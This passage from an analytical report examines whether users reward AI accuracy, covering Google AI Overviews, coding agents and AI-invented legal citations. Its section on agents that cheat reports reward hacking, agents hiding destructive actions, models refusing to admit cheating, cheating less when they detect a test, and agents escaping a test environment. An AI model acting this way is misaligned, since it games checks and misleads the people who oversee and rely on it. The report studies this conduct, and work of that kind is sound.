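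The stronger objection is that the test questions differ from what people usually search for. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed, so it is harder than ordinary searching. The Times article estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that ordinary searches go wrong as often as SimpleQA questions do, so the estimate is probably too high.

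The study also did not test whether people would have done better with the links alone. Its error rates are out of date, since Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Still, Google's objections do little to explain the change between October and February, because Oumi used the same questions both times.

Some of the errors reported in the Times article were easy to spot. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the summary said there were no credible reports that Hogan was dead. A newspaper headline about Hogan's death appeared directly underneath.

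A reader could open every linked source and still not catch other errors. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the correct year is 1986. One of the three links led to a Facebook page that did not mention the opening, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia article that gave both years.

Some people also gain from wrong summaries. To test how easily summaries could be manipulated, the podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google also ranked him first and cited his victory. Google said that most such examples are searches people wouldn't make. A business that wants a summary to call it the best in its field has a stronger reason than Germain to try this.

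### What happened when researchers hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen's records come from a field experiment with 1,065 American Google users. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 of them, Google looked the same. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page.

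The table compares the first two groups. The first three rows cover only searches for which Google produced a summary, even if the extension then removed it.

| Measure | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks to other websites per search, excluding ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total searches in two weeks | 98 | 93 |
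| Satisfaction with Google Search (1 to 5) | about 4 | about 4 |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The summaries reduced clicks to other websites by 38%, or 40% in Agarwal and Sen's updated results. They had no measurable effect on people's satisfaction, how easily they found information or how they rated its quality. Google produced summaries for about 42% of searches, yet more than 95% of people in each group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

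The experiment could have missed moderate effects on Google's income. Its results are consistent with anything from about 22% fewer searches to 12% more when the summaries were hidden. Ad clicks are so rare that a small change in them would be hard to detect. Everyone in the study already used Google as their main search engine, and two weeks gave them little time to switch. Google may offer summaries mainly to stop people from switching to ChatGPT over several years.

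People did object to a bigger change. Those sent to AI Mode rated Google around 3 out of 5 and dropped out more often, and many installed other extensions to get around it. The satisfaction ratings could therefore detect annoyance, which makes it more believable that hiding the summaries caused hardly any.

Agarwal and Sen varied whether people saw summaries, not how accurate the summaries were, so any conclusion about accuracy is an inference. If Google lost little when the summaries were removed entirely, it would probably gain little from making six more in every hundred correct. But a wrong summary can do harm that a missing one can't, and someone who misses a train because of it may hold that against Google. A better test would show people summaries with different error rates and follow them for months. A similar browser extension could do this, but researchers would have to justify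 deliberately giving people false information.

Readers who click less also notice fewer errors, because they often have to open a page to discover that the summary misreports it. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside the summaries attracted only about 8% of clicks. Even if that means 8% of all clicks to other websites in the study, that is about one click for every ten summaries.

### Why links can replace checking

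A link tells the reader that checking is possible. For many readers that seems to be enough, even if they never open it.

Li and Aral showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults text from real AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. They kept the text the same and varied what accompanied it. Adding links increased people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it, and links that were broken, wrong or invented had the same effect as valid ones.

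In another version, colours marked the parts of the text where the model had high or low confidence. This reduced trust, and the drop was larger when the colours marked only the low-confidence parts than when they marked both. On this evidence, readers would trust a search company less if it showed how confident it was in its answers, even though doing so would be more honest.

On average, participants trusted the same text slightly less when they believed AI had written it, although the significance of that result depended on the statistical method. The effect of links was significant for only three of the nine topics. Many of the topics were political disputes, where trust may depend more on whether readers like the answer than on whether they can look it up. The effect of links might differ for simple factual questions, such as when a museum opened.

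*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that displayed a web address only when someone moved the mouse over them. Some participants got addresses from relevant search results, while others got addresses the researchers had picked at random from the results for other people's questions.

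Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by an estimated 0.27. Random citations would therefore still raise trust by 0.13 points compared with none, although a difference that small could be chance.

Even the 0.27-point penalty for random citations is hard to interpret. People moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). In the rest, they saw the same small numbers whether the links were relevant or random, so some of the gap probably comes from differences between the people in the two groups. The experiment shows more clearly that people rarely checked the citations, since even the 9.8% includes cases where someone saw an address and never opened the page.

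Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less, though they may have checked because they already doubted it. The researchers had predicted this link from a theory that treats trust as the absence of monitoring. They found no significant fall in trust in the chatbot's next answers after someone uncovered a random citation. A reader who catches a bad citation may therefore keep using the product as before.

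### How citations affect votes

The same weakness shows up in votes. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 on a site where visitors compared two AI systems that could search the web. They used the method behind style control (see the section on chat assistants) to estimate how features of an answer related to its chance of winning.

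Answers with more citations did better. A test of whether the quality of those citations mattered used a language model to compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it.

| What the cited page did | Estimated weight in votes | Share won by an answer with more such citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Had no bearing on the claim | 0.27 | 57% |
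| Contradicted the claim | Not significant | — |

The last column is calculated from the weights and assumes that the two answers differ by one standard deviation in the number of such citations but are otherwise equal. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones.

Miroyan and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so these are correlations. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked it for its content. Some of the irrelevant links led to pages on closely related subjects, so a voter who glanced at one might reasonably have found it useful.

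Researchers seem harder to impress. In SciArena, a similar site where they vote on AI answers about the scientific literature, they favour citations that support the claims attached to them. They know the field and often recognise the papers, so they can tell when a citation doesn't belong, which someone looking up the side effects of a new medicine can rarely do.

Ordinary voters can reward some kinds of accuracy, though. Miroyan and colleagues also entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chat arena, one with web search and one without. They switched off citations so that links couldn't sway voters. Over all 544 votes, neither version was clearly ahead, but people who wanted to look up a fact significantly preferred the version that could search.

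Those voters may have recognised the right answers, or they may have liked the precise dates and names that search tends to supply. Either way, a company that improved its factual answers by adding web search would have gained votes without showing any links. This is the best sign in these studies that people sometimes choose the better-informed answer, and it comes from questions where at least some voters could probably tell which answer that was.

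### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, a Google AI Overview contained accusations that a Munich publishing house committed fraud and lured customers into subscription traps. The overview appeared in searches for the company's name plus the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested to people who typed the name. The publisher and its subsidiary GeraMond said Google had confused them with unrelated companies.

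Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February to get the summary corrected. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they submitted. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later versions of the summary included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

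By then the dispute was heading to court. Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information, and was responsible only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. It cited online reviews in which customers complained about the publisher's unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders. It also said the matter was no longer urgent because the summary had changed.

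On 28 May, LG München I ruled mostly for the publishers. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries are in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as ordinary search results would leave people with no legal remedy against falsehoods the system generated. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay 80% of the court costs.

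Google said it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June. In late July, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) still listed the injunction as in force. The injunction is a preliminary order from a court of first instance, so a higher court could overturn it.

The publishers accused in the summary brought the case, and the summary's readers took no part in it. A reader who believed the accusation might have bought a railway magazine from someone else, but lost very little and had no way of knowing it was false. The publishers knew immediately that it was false, could trace it to Google, and had enough at stake to hire lawyers.

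The ruling gives Google a reason to avoid false and damaging statements about people or companies that can sue. Google could easily reduce that risk by not showing summaries for searches that combine a company's name with a word like "scam". The ruling gives Google little reason to check facts like the opening date of the Bob Marley museum, because nobody is likely to sue over them.

### Why accuracy improved anyway

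Google's summaries became more accurate between October and February, even though readers didn't pay for them, rarely checked them and, in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hardly missed them. A company can evidently make its answers more accurate without much pressure from readers.

The simplest explanation is that Google upgraded Gemini, which it also uses in other products, some of which have paying customers. Ren and colleagues' results suggested that larger models tend to know more facts whatever their makers built them for. Google also publishes Gemini's scores on factual tests. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when working alone, and Google said that AI Overviews did better because they search the web first. A better score helps Google sell Gemini, even if no one using the free search engine notices the difference.

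The links got worse during the same upgrade. They are the only part of a summary that exists for checking, so they would have been an obvious place to start if readers had been pushing Google to improve. Li and Aral's participants trusted text with invalid links as much as text with valid ones, so Google could let the links get worse without losing that trust. Oumi suggests a technical cause, that models trained to reason at length may make more unsupported claims. One upgrade is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, or whether later versions of Gemini have reversed the decline.

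## Coding tools

A programmer can usually find out within minutes whether code works, while a wrong date in a search summary can go unnoticed for years. Many programming languages have a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the computer and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Programmers also write tests, which run the code on inputs with known answers. If a model writes a function that counts the days in a month, a test can check that it returns 28 for February 1900.

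Many developers now use coding agents, which do some of this checking themselves. An agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. When it finishes, it writes the programmer a summary of what it did.

The buyer is often an expert who knows which tool wrote the code. Switching takes minutes, because the code sits in ordinary files that any rival tool can open. Many developers don't need to switch, because they already use more than one tool. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, puts Anthropic's Claude Code at 66% and GitHub Copilot at 59% among the agents people use. The two shares add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of these people use both and can ask both to fix the same bug.

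For these reasons, the market for coding tools should reward accuracy more than the markets for chat and search do. One of the leading coding tools got worse in spring 2026, which provided a good test of this prediction.

### The Claude Code decline

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April 2026, traces the decline to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
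| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The effort setting in Claude Code controls how long the model thinks before it acts. More thinking generally gives better code, but it is slower and uses up more of the customer's allowance. Some users had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 thought for so long on "high" that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, "medium" was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained why in an in-product message. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and the company eventually changed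 the default back.

The bug came from an attempt to reduce the cost of resuming idle sessions. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers' usage limits run out faster.

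The instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words at the end. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a problem. The company later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction.

Anthropic sells coding tools to experts, yet the bug got past its human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and its staff's own use of the product. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Even after the reports came in, engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

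Anthropic credits users with making the fixes possible by using the product's feedback command and posting specific examples online. The most widely shared analysis was apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Laurenzo found that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing straight away. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning from view without reducing it. Laurenzo dates the shift to between late February and early March, so part of it may have come before the lower default and had another cause.

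Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that several customers said they had cancelled, but there is no count of how many did. Some were also angry that Anthropic had at first implied nothing was wrong. The company denies that it lacked transparency. On the day it published its explanation, it reset usage limits for all subscribers, in effect compensating them with computing time. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers of its rival coding tool, Codex.

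The users got Anthropic to reverse a deliberate decision, and the new default for its latest model, Opus 4.7, was a step above the old "high" setting. But it took them 34 days, even though they were professionals who used the product constantly and could check its work.

One reason is that a developer can easily see when code fails but not when failures become more common. Suppose a tool's success rate drops from 80% to 75%. A developer who gives it 20 tasks a week will see, on average, five failures a week instead of four. To distinguish that drop from chance by the usual statistical standards, they would need records of about 1,100 tasks from before the drop and 1,100 from after it, which is roughly a year of work for each. Thousands of users who pool their complaints can detect the drop much sooner, but Anthropic says even the pooled reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation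 at first.

### Why developers use tools they distrust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered its question about how much they trust the output of AI tools at work.

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
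| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 aren't comparable, because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow calls the rise from 31% to 87% a huge increase, but the 87% combines every answer that includes some trust. Someone who trusts only what they can verify counts as trusting in 2026 but might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025.

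In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, up from 31% in 2024 (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025). ADTmag (2026) describes a persistent complaint in that survey that output looks plausible and compiles but still wastes time. The share of developers already using AI tools still rose, from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In 2026, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so every day. Our World in Data points out that these are not random samples of developers, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

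Distrust and heavy use go together easily when checking is cheap. Suppose a function takes an hour to write by hand. Asking an agent for it and checking the result takes 10 minutes, and the agent gets it right 60% of the time. When it fails, the developer writes the function by hand after all. The average time is 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes, a little over half of what it took before. In general, trying the agent first saves time if:

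chance that the agent is right > time to ask and check ÷ time to do it by hand

If asking the agent and checking its answer takes 10 minutes, and doing the task by hand takes 60, the agent saves time on average when it is right more than about 17% of the time (10 ÷ 60). A developer could therefore sensibly use it all day while expecting most of its answers to be wrong. If asking and checking took 45 minutes, the threshold would be 75%, and the same agent would waste time.

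The tasks developers give to AI fit this account. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Mistakes in live systems affect customers immediately, and a developer can't always test a change safely first. The tools may also be worse at such work. Some developers probably use AI because their employer expects it, whatever they think of its accuracy.

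Developers who distrust a coding tool may still buy it, but their distrust affects what they use it for. A vendor can get them to use it for more of their work by making its output correct more often or easier to check.

### Do developers pay for models that solve more tasks?

A developer who checks every result and retries after a failure should care about the cost of a solved task:

cost per solved task = (price per attempt + cost of checking an attempt) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

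Suppose model A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt takes $5 worth of a developer's time. Each solved task then costs (1 + 5) ÷ 0.5 = $12. A model B that succeeds 90% of the time would be cheaper overall at any price below $5.80 per attempt. If checking were free, that limit would fall to $1.80. Most of what model B saves is the developer's time, so professional developers have good reason to pay several times as much for a more accurate model. This calculation only counts failures that the developer notices.

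Anthropic's effort setting provides some evidence, with fewer confounding factors than a comparison between vendors because the model and the subscription stay the same. Customers told Anthropic that they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose less effort for simple tasks. In that sense, they were willing to wait longer and use more of their allowance for accuracy. But most users had stayed on medium effort, and the customers who complained may have been the heaviest users, with harder problems than most.

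Revenue is harder to interpret. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, partly thanks to Claude Code, according to Nolan. But many customers had also switched from ChatGPT because they sided with Anthropic in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which was unrelated to how well Claude writes code. The complaints of March and April don't seem to have hurt Claude Code's popularity for long. It still led GitHub Copilot in the survey published in October, and slightly more developers wanted to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. Without monthly cancellation figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much business it lost because of the decline.

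Anthropic was also short of computing power at the time. It had limited use at peak hours, and it was testing a version of its $20-a-month plan without Claude Code on about 2% of new sign-ups. A vendor that can't serve everyone who wants to pay loses less than usual when a customer cancels, because it can use the computing power for another customer. Shortages therefore reduce the revenue a vendor loses when errors drive customers away, and they also make it tempting to save computing power by having models reason less. Anthropic says it doesn't deliberately degrade its models.

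Nolan also cites a report that the company had moved its business customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple the bill for heavy users. Under a flat subscription, retrying a failed task uses the vendor's computing power but brings in no extra revenue, whereas under usage-based pricing the customer pays for both attempts. Any reward for accuracy then depends on customers comparing the cost per solved task, as in the formula above, and not just the price per attempt.

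### Security flaws

Code can pass every test and still be dangerous. Suppose a model writes a login page that looks up names in a database. The page works for every ordinary name, so a test that tries only ordinary names won't reveal a problem. But if someone types database code into the name field, the database runs it and returns all the customers' records. Programmers call this SQL injection.

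Veracode, a security software company, regularly gives models ordinary programming tasks that don't mention security and checks the code for four kinds of security flaw. In its October 2026 round, the average model avoided the relevant flaw in 62% of tasks, up from 56% in July, which Veracode (2026) calls the first meaningful gain since 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, so even the best models left a flaw in more than a quarter of tasks. By contrast, models produce code that compiles almost 100% of the time, according to Trent (2026) in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*. Programmers see compilation errors immediately but can miss these security flaws.

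Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, breaks the results down by type of flaw.

| Flaw | Secure in July | Secure in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| All tasks | 56% | 62% |

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant code in a web page that other visitors' browsers then run. None of these three rates rose by more than three points, so most of the overall gain must have come from the fourth kind, log injection, which lets an attacker write false entries into a program's records. Vonk also notes that Veracode's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks per category, so it is hard to judge a change of a few points. Veracode benefits if companies worry about AI-written code. A developer who asks for secure code or scans it afterwards may well get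 fewer flaws.

Buyers don't seem to choose their coding tools by security scores. In April 2026, Veracode found security flaws in 52% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 50% for two earlier Claude models, compared with around 30% for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's revenue had recently more than tripled. Developers evidently valued something else about Claude more than secure code, or didn't know about the difference.

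Six months later, Claude Opus 5.5 left flaws in 27% of tasks and shared the lead. Anthropic may have worked on security because large customers asked for it or because Veracode's results were embarrassing. The gain may also have come with more general improvements, although size alone doesn't explain it. In Veracode's earlier results, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and coding models did no better than general ones.

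The weak reward for security makes sense because an attacker may find a flaw months after the developer accepted the code. Customers whose data leaks will blame the company that ran the website, which may not know which lines a model wrote. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned during the Claude Code decline that novice developers wouldn't catch such flaws. As AI lets more people build software they can't read, fewer buyers will have the expertise that makes this market unusual.

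Problems with hard-to-maintain code also tend to appear late. A model might write a shop's tax rate into six different files instead of storing it in one place. The shop works, and the tests pass. When the rate changes a year later, someone updates only five of the files, and some customers pay the wrong tax. By then the developer may be using a different tool, and the mistake looks like the fault of whoever made the update.

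### Agents that cheat

A model that writes code with a security flaw has usually done what the developer asked, but badly. An agent can also pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a days-in-month function is tested only on February 1900, an agent can pass the test by writing "if the year is 1900, return 28" and leaving the rest broken. If the agent then reports that it has fixed the function, the report is also dishonest.

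On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Not all of the tasks involve programming. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

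| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large for that. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers and advertises that Anthropic and OpenAI use its platform. OpenAI's models came first, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray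 Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

Cheating also depends on what the agent expects the buyer to check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Many busy developers create the same condition by accepting whatever passes the tests. Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading through a team. After an AI reviewer had rejected one agent's cheat, 34% of the agents cheated.

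### Do buyers reward true reports?

Agents often conceal what they have done. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Whether a vendor benefits from a coding agent that admits failure depends on how often users discover false claims of success. Suppose each admitted failure loses the vendor 50 cents' worth of goodwill, while each false claim loses it $5 if the user discovers the truth and nothing otherwise. The vendor then loses less when the agent admits failure if users discover more than 0.50 ÷ 5 = 10% of false claims. Users will discover nearly all of them if the code crashes the first time it runs, but may discover very few if the agent has written code just to pass the tests.

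Public complaints suggest that users notice some kinds of misbehaviour much more than others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects reports about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and uses a language model to sort them into overlapping categories. Of 3,607 reports, 43% involve overeager agents and 17% involve destructive actions, such as deleting files. Only 6% involve reward hacking and 1.2% involve tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and cheating may really be rarer than deleting things. But cheating is also harder to notice than a missing folder, because a successful cheat looks like finished work.

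Even someone looking for cheating can miss it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to elicit cheating and at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged some honest solutions. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered. An ordinary customer who read the same descriptions would probably have accepted the work.

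The coding market rewards code that works, to the extent that buyers check it, and rewards true reports only when false ones are likely to be discovered. Vendors still have a much stronger reason to be accurate than they do in search, because developers run the code anyway.

Newer models often cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The companies built these models before Gray Swan launched its tracker, so they had other reasons to reduce cheating. Customers may have complained, but vendors also use agents themselves and suffer when the agents misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

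It is too early to say whether buyers will act on the published cheating rates, which were only days old in early December. Veracode's results suggest many won't, since Claude's poor security scores didn't keep customers away. Companies that let agents work unsupervised have more reason to care, because they can't rely on a developer to notice when an agent cheats.

Published cheating rates depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's results, but on peralice's tasks Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%. When peralice added a line to one task stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative, but if they hold up, a model that recognises a test could earn a low published rate and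 still cheat more often on a customer's code.

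## Legal research and drafting

Lawyers use AI to find and summarise court decisions and to draft documents such as briefs and contracts. Some use general chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Others pay for specialist tools, such as LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI or Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which connect a language model to a legal database. In March 2026 the directory LegalTech Hub listed 806 vendors of such products, according to eDiscovery Today's *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI* (2026).

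### Why courts catch invented cases

A brief asks a judge to rule for one side and cites earlier decisions in support. Unlike code, which programmers check in the hope that it works, a brief is also checked by the other side's lawyers, who are paid to find its weak points. A citation to a case that doesn't exist is one of the most useful they can find, and they can confirm it within minutes by searching a legal database. The judge can repeat the search, and the resulting order is normally public.

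Competent lawyers must also verify the law an opponent cites against them, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, and an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier describes judges criticising lawyers who miss the other side's mistakes. Sometimes the lawyer at fault has to pay for this checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

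Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, summarises the case. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because they had only a limited subscription to a legal research service. Their brief cited at least six nonexistent decisions, including one called Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

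Opponents and judges still miss some fabrications. Belanger (2025) reports in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a Georgia judge sided with a party who had apparently relied on invented cases, and that an appeal court vacated the order in June 2025. Catching fabrications also depends on at least one side being careful. Embry (2026) reports in *A Pox On Everyone's House* that a Mississippi court disqualified all four attorneys in a case, on both sides, in June 2026.

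### What the database records

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Most entries involve false citations.

| Date | Cases listed |
| --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 116 |
| January 2026 | 719 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
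| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest figure. The total can only go up, and some of the early growth came from Charlotin finding older cases, so the number of new cases per quarter is more informative. It has fallen throughout 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, which at the same pace would be about 200 for the full quarter. The real fall may be smaller, because some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet.

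The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October and counted the American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492, and lawyers for 587, or 39%. Among the entries involving lawyers:

| Recorded in the entry | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the AI tool | 117 | 20% |
| Professional sanction | 116 | 20% |
| Payment of more than $1 | 158 | 27% |
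| Payment of $5,000 or more | 69 | 12% |

ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 57 of the 117 entries that name a tool, and Claude in 14. Between 30 and 40 of the entries name a product sold to lawyers. These numbers can't show which tool is safest, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each one without getting into trouble.

The median payment was $3,000. The largest, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, was $110,204.38. Some of the payments are fines, and others reimburse the opponent's legal fees.

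The database also can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million filed in the US since January 2023, and gets about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio sells software to lawyers, so it benefits if the risk looks small, though it acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI. If AI had been used in only a tenth of them, the rate would be about one per 4,000 AI-assisted cases.

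Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That view goes against his commercial interest, since he also sells PelAIkan, a program that checks citations.

### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn took 114 American cases involving lawyers from the database, with court orders from June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up the firms behind the filings. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

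The typical offender was therefore a lawyer in a small practice representing a plaintiff. But the study doesn't compare these shares with how much litigation small firms handle, so it doesn't show whether their lawyers are more careless. They may just have nobody else to check their briefs. The database would also omit any mistake that a large firm corrected before a judge wrote about it.

Even large firms get caught with AI errors in their court filings. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for errors in an emergency motion in the case of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, the firm's three-page list contained about three dozen errors, many of them invented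 passages attributed to real cases. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found some of the errors before Sullivan & Cromwell did.

Sullivan & Cromwell already required its lawyers to take a course before using AI tools, and the course told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the apology, wrote that staff had not followed the firm's AI policies. The firm didn't say which tool had produced the errors.

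### Who pays for the mistake

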